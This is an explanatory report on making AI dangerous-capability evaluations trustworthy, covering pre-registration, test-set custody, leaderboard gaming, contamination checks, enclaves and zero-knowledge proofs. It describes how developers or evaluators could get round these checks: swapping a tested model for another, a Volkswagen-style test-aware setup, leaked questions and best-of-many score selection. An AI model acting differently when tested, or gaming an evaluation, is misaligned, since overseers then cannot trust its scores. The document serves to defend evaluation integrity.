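The usual answer is to register the tuning procedure but not the final prompts. Calder could register its 200 staff hours, a set of practice tasks that don't count towards the result, and a stopping rule, such as stopping when three changes in a row each raise the practice score by less than two points. It would then freeze the setup and run the scored tasks once. *Strangers to Themselves* used this order, fixing every setting on one part of the data before a single evaluation on the rest. If the hours run out while the practice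 score is still rising, Calder should follow OpenAI's advice and report the result as a lower bound.

Pre-registration divides the work into exploratory testing, in which evaluators look for whatever they can find, and confirmatory testing, in which they check a claim they fixed beforehand. Exploratory findings can still be important. Suppose Heron stays below the threshold in the planned runs, but then an engineer tries a new prompt and Heron breaks into the network. If the break-in is genuine, it proves that Heron is capable of it, however many prompts the engineer tried first, and a real attacker could also keep trying prompts. If Heron fails to break in during an unplanned run, that proves much less, because a different prompt might have worked. Calder should therefore report the break-in prominently, label it exploratory and register a second round to measure how often the new prompt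 succeeds.

Even with a budget and a stopping rule, outsiders have to trust that the staff made a real effort. Calder's records can show how long people worked and what they tried, but they won't include ideas that someone withheld.

Evaluators may also say that they have no time to write a plan before a release. Carro and colleagues consider their protocol poorly suited to very short timelines, but AISI adopted pre-registration partly because of such timelines. AISI plans before it gets the model, when there is less time pressure, and can reuse the plan for later models with small changes.

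### Keeping parts of a plan secret

A public plan carries the same two risks as leaked test questions. The developer could prepare its model for the test, and hazardous details could help an attacker. The first risk mostly ends when the test is over, but the second can last for years.

An embargo is enough to address the first risk. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of a language model specialised in longevity, registered a plan on OSF and kept it closed until the results were posted. It also gave a digital fingerprint of the file, so readers can check that the plan they open is the one the paper describes.

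For lasting hazards, McCaslin and colleagues recommend selective disclosure. The developer omits sensitive details from its public report, gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that third party in the report. Evaluators could divide their plans in the same way. Calder could publish the model version, number of tasks, budget, scoring rule and exclusions, and seal the tasks and attack methods. It might also seal the threshold until the test is over, in case the developer aims for a score just below it. A third party would still have to confirm that the sealed tasks were suitable and that Calder used them.

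Sealed plans create a new way to cheat. Calder could seal five plans with five different thresholds and later open only the one that fits the results. To prevent this, the repository could publish an entry for every plan as soon as it arrives, sealed or not, with the names of the evaluator and the model. Readers would then see five entries and ask about the four plans that Calder hadn't opened.

### Late plans and biased plans

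A timestamp proves that a plan existed on a certain date, but the evaluator may already have run the test. Calder could test Heron in May, choose its favourite scoring method, register it in June and pretend to begin testing in July. Carro and colleagues argue that public registration discourages this, because reviewers can ask for changes. Even a small change to the tasks would leave Calder with secret results that no longer matched its plan.

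Thomas and colleagues' stricter solution is to register the plan before the model exists. Researchers finalize their procedure using current models, register it, and then must use the first eligible model that a developer releases afterwards. The team tested this with two questions whose answers were known: how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none), and how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days (about half the time).

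Researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination gave a misleading answer on one model, they checked whether it did so again on the next model released. It did not in 17 of 23 cases for the first question and 32 of 44 for the second. They also registered the experiment itself, and 6 of the 7 combinations that had misled them on the previous model did not mislead them on the next one.

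Chance may explain much of this. In the calorie test, a combination counted as misleading if at least 53 of 100 answers favoured the second day. Random guessing would reach 53 about 31% of the time, so lucky results would fail to repeat about 69% of the time, close to the observed 73%. Registration is largely meant to stop lucky results, so this doesn't count against the method. But the figures may overstate how well it would stop someone who had carefully built a setup to mislead on many models.

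A dangerous-capability evaluator can't wait for the next model when the decision is whether to release this one. It could instead register its plan before getting access, and the developer's logs would show whether anyone at Calder had used Heron before registering. Outsiders would then have to rely on those logs, and the developer may want a favorable result as much as Calder does.

Calder could also register a biased plan on time and follow it exactly. The plan might specify a small token budget, a very hard network and a threshold that no existing model could reach. Registration still helps because critics can object before anyone knows the result, when nobody can accuse them of simply disliking the answer. A fully sealed plan doesn't give this protection because critics can't read it. In an adversarial collaboration, critics also help write the plan.

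Reviewers should ask how likely the plan is to detect the ability if the model has it. Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of participants without AI and 40% of those with it to complete the core tasks, but only 7% and 5% did. With so few successes, they estimated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. That was an honest misjudgement, which the team reported, but a biased evaluator could deliberately choose a task that is too hard. One way to catch this is to try the plan on an older model that has already shown the ability in other tests. If the plan doesn't flag that model, a low score for Heron is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

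## Keeping test questions secret, and from whom

A registered plan can commit Calder Labs to testing Heron on 40 particular break-in tasks, but the result means little if Heron's developer has trained the model to pass or fail them. Evaluators use held-out test sets to prevent this, and anyone relying on the results needs to know who could have read the questions.

### A chain of custody for test questions

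Like police evidence, a test set needs a chain of custody, a record of everyone who handles it from the day somebody writes the questions to the day the custodian retires them.

| Step | What the custodian should log | What the log could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | Authors, dates, who paid them | A copy that an author kept |
| Ownership | The contract, including who may see or share the questions | Verbal side agreements |
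| Storage | Who has access, and each time someone opens the files | A photograph of the screen |
| Review | Which reviewer saw which questions | What a reviewer remembers |
| Running | Model version, whose computers it ran on, number of runs | Whether the host kept the questions |
| Scoring | Version of the answer key, every score sent to a developer | Scores passed on informally |
| Retirement | Date and reason, and the questions if they are safe to publish | Leaks before that date |

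Large test sets involve many people. If 60 authors each have a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. A leak does much less damage if each author has seen only their own questions, so the log should record who saw which questions as well as who had access.

Secret questions can leak when the test is run, because most leading models are available only on their developers' own servers. To get Heron's answers, Calder would have to send its questions to Heron's developer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, note that developers who serve their own models can collect every test prompt sent to them. Calder could get the developer to promise not to keep the questions, run the model on someone else's computers, or use secure hardware that hides the questions from the developer.

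The custodian should also commit in advance to a rule for retiring a test set, for example after a maximum number of scored runs or any confirmed leak. Otherwise it could retire the set just after a favoured model had done badly on it.

### FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute over who holds the test questions concerns FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, introduced it in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's support for the test became public the same day, in a footnote to a revised version of Epoch's paper.

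A month later, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms:

- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50.
- Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.
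- Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the launch in November and received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.
- The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians writing the problems that an AI company was paying for them. Many of them didn't know, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more systematic and open with them.

OpenAI had also promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally, according to The Decoder. Outsiders can't check a promise like that without access to the company's training data. Even if OpenAI kept the promise, it could still use the problems to choose between versions of a model, for example by scoring ten versions and continuing with the best. Nothing in Epoch's account suggests that OpenAI did so. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's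 score accurately, but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on the holdout set.

That holdout set wasn't finished when o3's score made headlines, so Epoch AI had no completed set of problems for checking whether OpenAI's access had made a difference. The summary at the top of Epoch's clarification lists the set as an existing exception to OpenAI's access, but in the text below, Epoch writes that it was still "finalizing" the set.

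OpenAI would own the 50 holdout problems too, but would receive only the questions, not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called this an illusion of a holdout. He argued that if Epoch could pay mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI could pay others to do the same, or buy the solutions from the original authors. He is right that a determined cheat could get round the arrangement, but it would take a scheme involving outside mathematicians, any of whom might talk. Withholding the solutions is better protection against carelessness, such as an employee copying a folder of answers into the training data. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently, but Epoch later scored o3 itself.

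Epoch's record-keeping has improved since then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists dated changes to the problems, the grading and the token budget. It also discloses that OpenAI ran its own o3 test on a 180-problem version of the set, whereas Epoch uses 290, and that xAI paid for the evaluation of its Grok 4 model while Epoch kept full control over publication. Epoch ran a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on another company's servers "for data security". This protected the questions but caused so many technical errors that Epoch had to score the model on a random sample of 100 problems.

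When Epoch tested a mathematics system built by Google, Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves. According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Google's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work during the test. This is much better than giving a developer the test set, but outsiders still have to take the two organisations' word that nobody looked.

The original ownership issue remains. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which describes the version released in June 2026, still lists OpenAI as having exclusive access to some of the problems. A simple remedy would be to publish every model's score on those problems separately from its score on the rest. If OpenAI's models did unusually well on the problems OpenAI can see, compared with other companies' models, readers would have reason to be suspicious.

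### Bringing the model to the questions

In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement agency, launched a programme called AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE. Under the plan that NIST (2026) published, developers submit models to NIST instead of receiving questions from it. The programme works as follows:

1. A data provider gives NIST an original dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it.
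2. NIST publishes a specification of the task and the scoring method, but not the data.
3. A developer volunteers a model, and NIST tests models in the order in which they arrive.
4. NIST runs the model on the hidden data in a sequestered (closed-off) environment.
5. NIST posts the results with the name of the organisation that submitted the model.

NIST's *AITE Overview* promises results for all submitted systems. If NIST keeps to this, a developer can't submit several models and hide the ones that did badly. Testing models in order of arrival also limits NIST's power to favour a company. NIST has more discretion over the questions, because in the early phases it chooses data providers by how easy their tests are to add and their expected impact.

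The first three tests in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* cover controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), checking genetic variants, and recognizing emergencies in video images, with 641, 10,000 and 3,000 trials respectively. None of them concerns dangerous capabilities. The overview lists only one model so far, an unnamed open-source example, and companies may be less willing to hand over a valuable unreleased model. NIST offers to protect both data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material, so developers, like data providers, have to trust NIST's security.

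ARC Prize, a nonprofit that creates puzzle tests for AI, keeps separate sets of secret puzzles depending on how much the testing exposes them. For ARC-AGI-2, its 2025 test, it used a "semi-private" set for commercial models that run on their developers' servers, and a private set for a public competition in which entrants submitted their programs to run offline. If the semi-private puzzles leaked, the private ones would still be usable, but the best commercial models were tested only on the less protected semi-private set.

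| | FrontierMath | AITE | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who supplies the questions | Mathematicians working for Epoch | Outside data providers | ARC Prize |
| Who can see them before the test | Epoch, and OpenAI for a subset | NIST and the data provider | ARC Prize |
| Where the model runs | Usually the developer's servers | NIST's closed environment | Developer's servers (semi-private set) or offline (private set) |
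| Main thing to trust | OpenAI's promise, and developers not keeping questions | NIST's security and the data provider's discretion | Developers not keeping semi-private questions |

In some private tests, one company fills nearly every role. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* describes how Scale AI, which sells training data, keeps its own hidden questions, uses its own expert judges and publishes the ranking. This makes leaks to developers less likely, but no other organisation has records to check Scale's against.

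### How scores reveal answers

A test set can become less reliable even if nobody outside reads the answers, because every score reveals a little about them. Suppose a competition has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. An entrant who knows nothing submits a sheet of random guesses, keeps it if it scores above 50%, and reverses every answer if it scores below 50%. The entrant repeats this many times, then answers each question by majority vote among the sheets. This gives a score of about 60% with 100 sheets and about 79% with 1,000, though the entrant would still do no better than chance on new questions.

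Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a scoreboard that resists this attack. It gives an entrant a new score only if the latest submission beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the entrant can't learn from small ups and downs. With *k* submissions and *n* test questions, Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the best score is at most roughly:

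(log k ÷ n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary scoreboard, the error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 can therefore make the error ten times as large, while the Ladder's bound rises by about 26%.

The guarantee needs a large test. With 100 submissions, and leaving aside the constant that the formula omits, the bound is about 8 percentage points on a test of 10,000 questions. On a test of 48, the size of FrontierMath's hardest private section before its 2026 revision, it is about 46 points, which is too loose to be useful. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that if one participant uses several accounts, the number of questions needed for the same accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A custodian should therefore count all submissions from a company and its partners together.

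These are worst cases. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to real entries from a competition on the website Kaggle, they found little overfitting (improvement on the test questions that doesn't carry over to new ones), and the Ladder's ranking was very close to the ordinary one. Most entrants were presumably trying to build a good program rather than extract the answers, but a custodian can't count on that when a company's release date depends on the score.

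*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a different design, in which developers work with their own practice data and use the hidden set only to check their results. If the practice score is close to the hidden score, the custodian only confirms this. If it isn't, the custodian reports the hidden score with random noise added. A confirmation reveals so little that the number of safe checks grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided that the number of failed checks stays within a limit that grows with the square of its size. The hidden set therefore becomes unreliable mainly when developers repeatedly submit results that fail the check.

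For a dangerous-capability evaluation, a custodian could apply the same idea by telling the developer only whether the model crossed the threshold. But the developer may need details of a failure to fix it, and each detail reveals something about the test. The custodian could therefore keep two hidden sets of questions, one for detailed feedback and another for the final decision. Neither design prevents someone from reading the questions directly.

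### Picking the best of 27

Developers can also get a flattering score by privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by luck. On average, the highest score will be about two standard errors above the true value (a standard error is the typical size of a chance error in a score). On a 400-question test where each version's true score is 50%, one standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the highest score would be about 55%. If a low score were the reassuring result, a developer could publish the lowest one instead, which would be about 45%.

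Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, and companies often advertise their rankings. Singh and colleagues sampled these contests from January to March 2025 and found 27 private model versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Companies could keep the scores of rejected versions secret.

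The researchers entered two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could help. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI developer that competes in the same ranking. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared in few contests.

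In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which ran the site, rejected much of the criticism. It pointed out that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and said any developer could test privately. It also objected to a simulation in the paper that showed large gains from private testing. The paper describes that gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 versions with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users voted.

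LMArena was right that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. If those are 95% margins, chance would produce a gap of at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a developer who picks the best of many versions benefits from this chance variation. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high. That is twice LMArena's estimate, which is presumably based on more votes, and well below the paper's highest figure.

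*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that seems to come from LMArena, objects more importantly that choosing a version isn't bias if it really is better, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. New votes after release can separate a better model from a lucky one, because luck in the earlier votes doesn't carry over. But they can't show how many versions the developer tried, or whether the winner is better at anything besides pleasing the site's users. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first replies, on social media, didn't address developers picking their best score and hiding the rest.

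The two sides also proposed different remedies. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a fixed number of private versions at a time, such as three. A limit of three in total would reduce the average inflation from 2 standard errors to about 0.8, but with a limit of three at a time, a company could test three more the following month. Publishing every score would be more effective because readers could count the attempts, as they can with a trial registry.

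LMArena, now called Arena, chose to rely on new votes. The current policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven Model Evaluation* still allows companies to test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. If a company later releases one of those versions, its score is marked "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. For models with a public early release on the site, the company must also confirm in writing that the version it will sell is identical to the one on the site. These rules correct for most of the luck in early scores, but the failed versions remain hidden.

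Outsiders can still calculate how many versions a developer could have secretly tested before a published lead lost its statistical support. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) provides a method. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so testing 27 of them is less likely to produce a high score by luck than testing 27 unrelated models. In the paper's examples, 27 related versions needed the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. One lead on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, would lose its statistical support if the developer had tried just three versions.

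Even if each developer had tried only one version, 391 of the 394 comparisons between neighbouring models on that ranking would have lacked statistical support, so hidden attempts did not matter for most leads.

### Tests for contamination

If test questions may have leaked, an evaluator can look for signs that the model was trained on them. An evaluator with access to the training data can search for the questions directly. Developers rarely allow this, so outsiders depend on indirect tests.

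One such test uses the order of the questions. If a model has never seen a test file, the file's original order should be no more predictable to it than any other. The evaluator compares the probability the model assigns to the text in its original order with those it assigns to 99 random orders. For an uncontaminated model, the original has a 1% chance of being the most probable of the 100. The test requires access to these probabilities, which many commercial developers don't reveal. It also fails if somebody shuffled the questions before training.

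Evaluators can also write new questions in the same style and compare the scores. Suppose Heron answers 80% of 200 old questions and 70% of 200 new ones. A gap that large would appear by chance only about 2% of the time, so probably either the old questions leaked or the new ones are harder. But if only 10 of the old questions had leaked, and Heron could already answer 7 of them, the leak would raise its score by 1.5 points, which is too little for a test of this size to detect.

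Mistakes in the answer key provide another clue. If Heron repeatedly gives the same wrong answers as a faulty key, it has probably seen the key, unless the mistakes are ones that anybody might make. For the FrontierMath problems whose answers it has corrected, Epoch could check whether OpenAI's models gave the old wrong answers more often than other companies' models did.

All of these tests look for traces of particular questions, so they are poor at detecting practice on similar ones. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of Chatbot Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions of the same kind. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not apply to human votes on the live site. Even so, the experiment shows how much practising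 on the same type of question can raise a model's test score. Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the test is supposed to measure. If Heron's developer trained it on thousands of simulated networks, Heron may really have become better at breaking into networks.

The tests also can't detect whether a developer used the questions only to choose between versions of its model, because no test material would have entered the training data. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the questions stayed secret, and the access log remains important.

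### The cost of secrecy

Secret questions are hard for outsiders to check. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The following month, it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, which together made up 42% of the total. Companies and journalists had been quoting scores on the faulty version for up to a year and a half.

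*AI co-mathematician*, which appeared in May, reports that Google's mathematics system solved 23 of 48 problems in FrontierMath's hardest section. In June Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems in that section and removed 7, so some of the system's 25 failures may have been due to errors in the problems. Such errors don't necessarily favour any company. Publishing a problem doesn't guarantee that it is correct either, as one of FrontierMath's few public problems contained a mistake that Epoch corrected only in January 2026. But thousands of mathematicians could have checked a public set, while only Epoch, its reviewers and OpenAI could check most of this one.

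A biased choice of questions is harder to notice than a wrong answer. If a custodian happened to favour the kinds of problem that one company's models handle well, the ranking would be unfair even if every question were correct. The choice of judge can have the same effect, as in the simulation in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*.

Custodians can let outsiders check much about a test without revealing the questions. NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) explains where AITE's emergency images came from, how people labelled them and how NIST will score the answers. The scoring formula weights a false alarm 20 times as heavily as a missed emergency and assumes that only 1% of scenes show an emergency. Under these weights, a model that never reports an emergency gets a penalty of 1. A model that catches every emergency but raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 quiet scenes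 gets a worse penalty of 1.98. NIST may have good reasons for these weights, but a fire chief could object to them without seeing the images.

A custodian can also publish retired questions and a random sample of current ones, and let critics inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement. The sample has to be random so that the custodian can't release only its best questions. If 42% of the problems are faulty, a reviewer who can recognise the faults and back-checks five problems at random has a 93% chance of finding at least one faulty problem. Each extra reader makes a leak a little more likely, but for FrontierMath a few more readers early on would probably have been worth the risk.

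Some tests need no secret answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, written in a form that lets a computer check any proof. Everyone can inspect the questions, and no answer key exists to leak. A developer can prepare for these problems freely, because a model that solves one has still done something new. But once somebody publishes a proof, later models can learn it, and the problem stops being a useful test.

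Evaluators can rarely publish the questions used in dangerous-capability evaluations, because doing so could help an attacker or let the developer prepare its model. When the questions are secret, outsiders have to trust their custodian to choose fair ones and correct errors. They can at least ask the custodian to name anyone outside its organisation who has read the questions, and to publish their objections.

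## Proving which test was run on which model

Calder Labs could register a careful plan, keep its questions secret and still test the wrong model, because it sends its questions to the developer's servers and gets back answers under the name Heron. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that a developer may want to use one version of a model for evaluations and another for customers, since the version that sells best may not do best in a safety test. Calder could cheat too, by asking easier questions than the registered ones or by reporting only one of five runs, and outsiders would see only a score whichever party cheated.

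### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its fingerprint or to make two files with the same fingerprint.

Calder can therefore publish the fingerprints of its plan, questions and scoring code before the test, somewhere it can't edit them later. After the test, it reveals the files to everyone or to a reviewer, who recomputes the fingerprints. If they match the published ones, Calder hasn't changed the files.

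Short or guessable files need extra protection. If Calder published the fingerprint of an answer key for ten questions with four options each, the developer could compute the fingerprints of all 1,048,576 possible keys within seconds and see which one matched. To prevent this, Calder adds a long random value to the file before computing the fingerprint and keeps the value secret until revealing both. The developer would then have to guess the random value too, and a 256-bit value has about 10⁷⁷ possibilities.

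If the questions are too dangerous to publish, Calder can compute a separate fingerprint for each one, with its own random value, and publish all the fingerprints. Later, a public random draw picks ten questions for Calder to reveal. Calder can't improve those ten first, because it committed to every question before the draw.

A matching fingerprint doesn't show that Calder used the file. The developer can also publish a fingerprint of Heron's weights (the numbers the model learned in training), but someone who sends a question to a server can't see which weights produced the answer.

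### Mutual privacy

Calder could settle the matter by running Heron on its own computers, but developers rarely hand over weights that are expensive to produce. If the developer runs the test instead, Calder risks exposing its questions. Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem. They write that it isn't clear whether evaluators could verify a developer's promise not to store their questions.

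Bucknall and colleagues compare the risk to the Volkswagen scandal. The company's cars had software that recognised an official emissions test from clues such as speed and steering wheel position, and adjusted the emission controls accordingly. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the servers.

Secrecy can also make an evaluation worse. After METR, then called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more access and information, even if evaluators then had to rediscover some things. Calder could compromise by accepting the developer's help with elicitation on practice tasks and keeping only the scored tasks secret.

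### Secure enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. Phones use enclaves to protect fingerprint data and passwords. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a developer and an evaluator can share one:

1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature.
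2. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads.
3. The developer and the evaluator each send a fresh random number. The chip returns it with the software fingerprints in a signed report, the attestation. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
4. Each side compares the fingerprints with those of the software it agreed to.
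5. If they match, the developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
6. Once both sides approve the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

The chip will sign a report about any software, including a program that sends the questions straight to the developer, so both sides have to review the code. If part of the code is a trade secret, Trask and colleagues propose restricting that part to a list of approved operations that can't send data out of the enclave, such as adding tables of numbers.

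In the first trial, in 2024, Anthropic and AISI tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software for these tests, says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial provided useful feedback but did not protect anyone's confidential material.

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a later test, this time with real secrets, of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium, about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. No model had processed these prompts before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set on harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined,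 neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

The evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and the team judged it too much work to replace, so outsiders couldn't inspect all the code. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't rebuild it and get the same fingerprint, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

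An enclave should keep its contents secret unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together to break into it. In this pilot the cloud provider also owned the model, so it had a stake in the result. A cloud company without a stake would have been a better host. AVERI's own staff judged the answers, and an attestation can't show whether they did so fairly.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that also lets the public check the result. The enclave signs a record that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the test code, and publishes it in a public log. Customers can then use the model inside another enclave, which stops if the model's fingerprint differs from the one in the record. This would prevent the developer from swapping models after the test, but only for customers whose requests go through such an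 enclave.

The prototype ran on an ordinary processor, which made it very slow. The table compares it with two setups without an enclave. Accuracy is the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, same number of cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
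| Graphics processor (GPU) | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave roughly doubled the running time, and the lack of a GPU made it another 22 times longer. At 1.84 tokens per second, generating the 100 million tokens that Calder registered for one break-in attempt would take more than a year and a half. Memory limits also forced Schnabl and colleagues to use a compressed version of the model in the enclave, which probably explains some of the lower accuracy. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, compression could make a model look safer than it is.

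Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which remove most of this penalty. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) measured a delay of just under 1% for a model with about 32 billion parameters (weights) and long inputs. Trask and colleagues put the overhead below 5%, citing the chip maker NVIDIA rather than their own measurements. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing. Their pilot used a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the largest models need many GPUs. They describe extending the method to large clusters as the next step.

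Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves, for example by tampering with how a chip addresses its memory. An attestation includes the version of the chip's built-in software, so users can refuse versions with known flaws, but this doesn't protect them from flaws nobody has reported. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makes of hardware so that readers can choose which attestation to trust, but a flaw in any one make could then expose the model or the questions.

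### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used such proofs in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* to show that a model with fixed, private weights had reached a stated score on public questions. The evidence is mathematical, so nobody has to trust a chip maker.

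The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which serves as their fingerprint. It then runs the model on the questions and produces a proof that the committed weights generated the answers. The checker verifies the proof and, as in *NanoZK* (2026), confirms that the commitment belongs to the model the developer announced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which studies similar proofs about training, points out that the developer can make the commitment once and reuse it in later audits.

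Checking can be much quicker than repeating the calculation because errors tend to fail random tests. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying tables *A* and *B*, each with 4,096 rows and columns, gives table *C*. Repeating the work in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column *r* of zeros and ones and test whether:

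A(Br) = Cr

This takes about 50 million multiplications. If *C* is wrong, each test has at least a 50% chance of exposing it, so a wrong table would pass 20 tests less than one time in a million. Proof systems use more elaborate methods, in which the checker never sees the weights.

Producing the proof takes most of the computing time. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) demonstrated proofs for an image-recognition model and left language models to future work. A later system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter language model and about 2 seconds to check the proof, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

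*Sable* (2026) reports proving times per parameter and token that are 40 to 64 times shorter than zkLLM's, partly because it used a faster GPU. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that is roughly 0.015 to 0.024 seconds per token. A test of 400 questions with 1,000 tokens each would need about two to three hours of proving on one GPU. A single break-in attempt of 100 million tokens would need 18 to 28 days, and probably more, because each token takes longer to prove when the model has to take a long text into account.

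Sable's proofs aren't yet zero-knowledge, so they could reveal something about the weights. A rival system, FlashProve, produces zero-knowledge proofs with a similar amount of computation per parameter used. Its developers have tried it on a much larger model, but with texts of only 1,024 tokens.

Proving only part of the calculation takes less computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the calculation in a sample of a model's layers, the stages through which it processes text. It did this for a model with 70 billion parameters, though only in a single run. Like random back-checks, sampling can miss a change. If a developer altered one layer out of 80 and a checker sampled ten, the chance of catching the change would be 12.5%. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a method that commits to the whole calculation in about 6 milliseconds and then reveals small parts of it. But the method relies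 on assumptions about how models behave rather than on cryptography, and each check exposes some of the weights.

Zero-knowledge proofs can't keep test questions secret from the developer, who has to run the model and build the proof. Bucknall and colleagues criticise South's method for this reason. Such proofs therefore suit public tests better, while enclaves can protect both sides' secrets. Charnock and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that both techniques probably had to become more efficient and less burdensome before evaluators could rely on them at scale.

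### Buying access anonymously

Once Heron is on sale, an outsider can check whether the model was swapped without using cryptography. Somebody with no visible link to Calder buys ordinary access, asks the public model questions like those in the test, and compares the scores. Researchers exposed Volkswagen in much the same way, by measuring its cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

The buyer should use new questions of the same kind, because the developer will see what the buyer asks and might recognise the original questions. The new questions should also be ones Heron's safety filters allow. Evaluators often test a model with its filters off, so a refusal from the public version wouldn't show that the underlying model was different.

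If the version supplied for testing answered 60% of 400 questions correctly and the public version answered 50% of another 400, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Smaller gaps take more questions to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3 percentage points, the buyer would need about 4,200 questions for each version.

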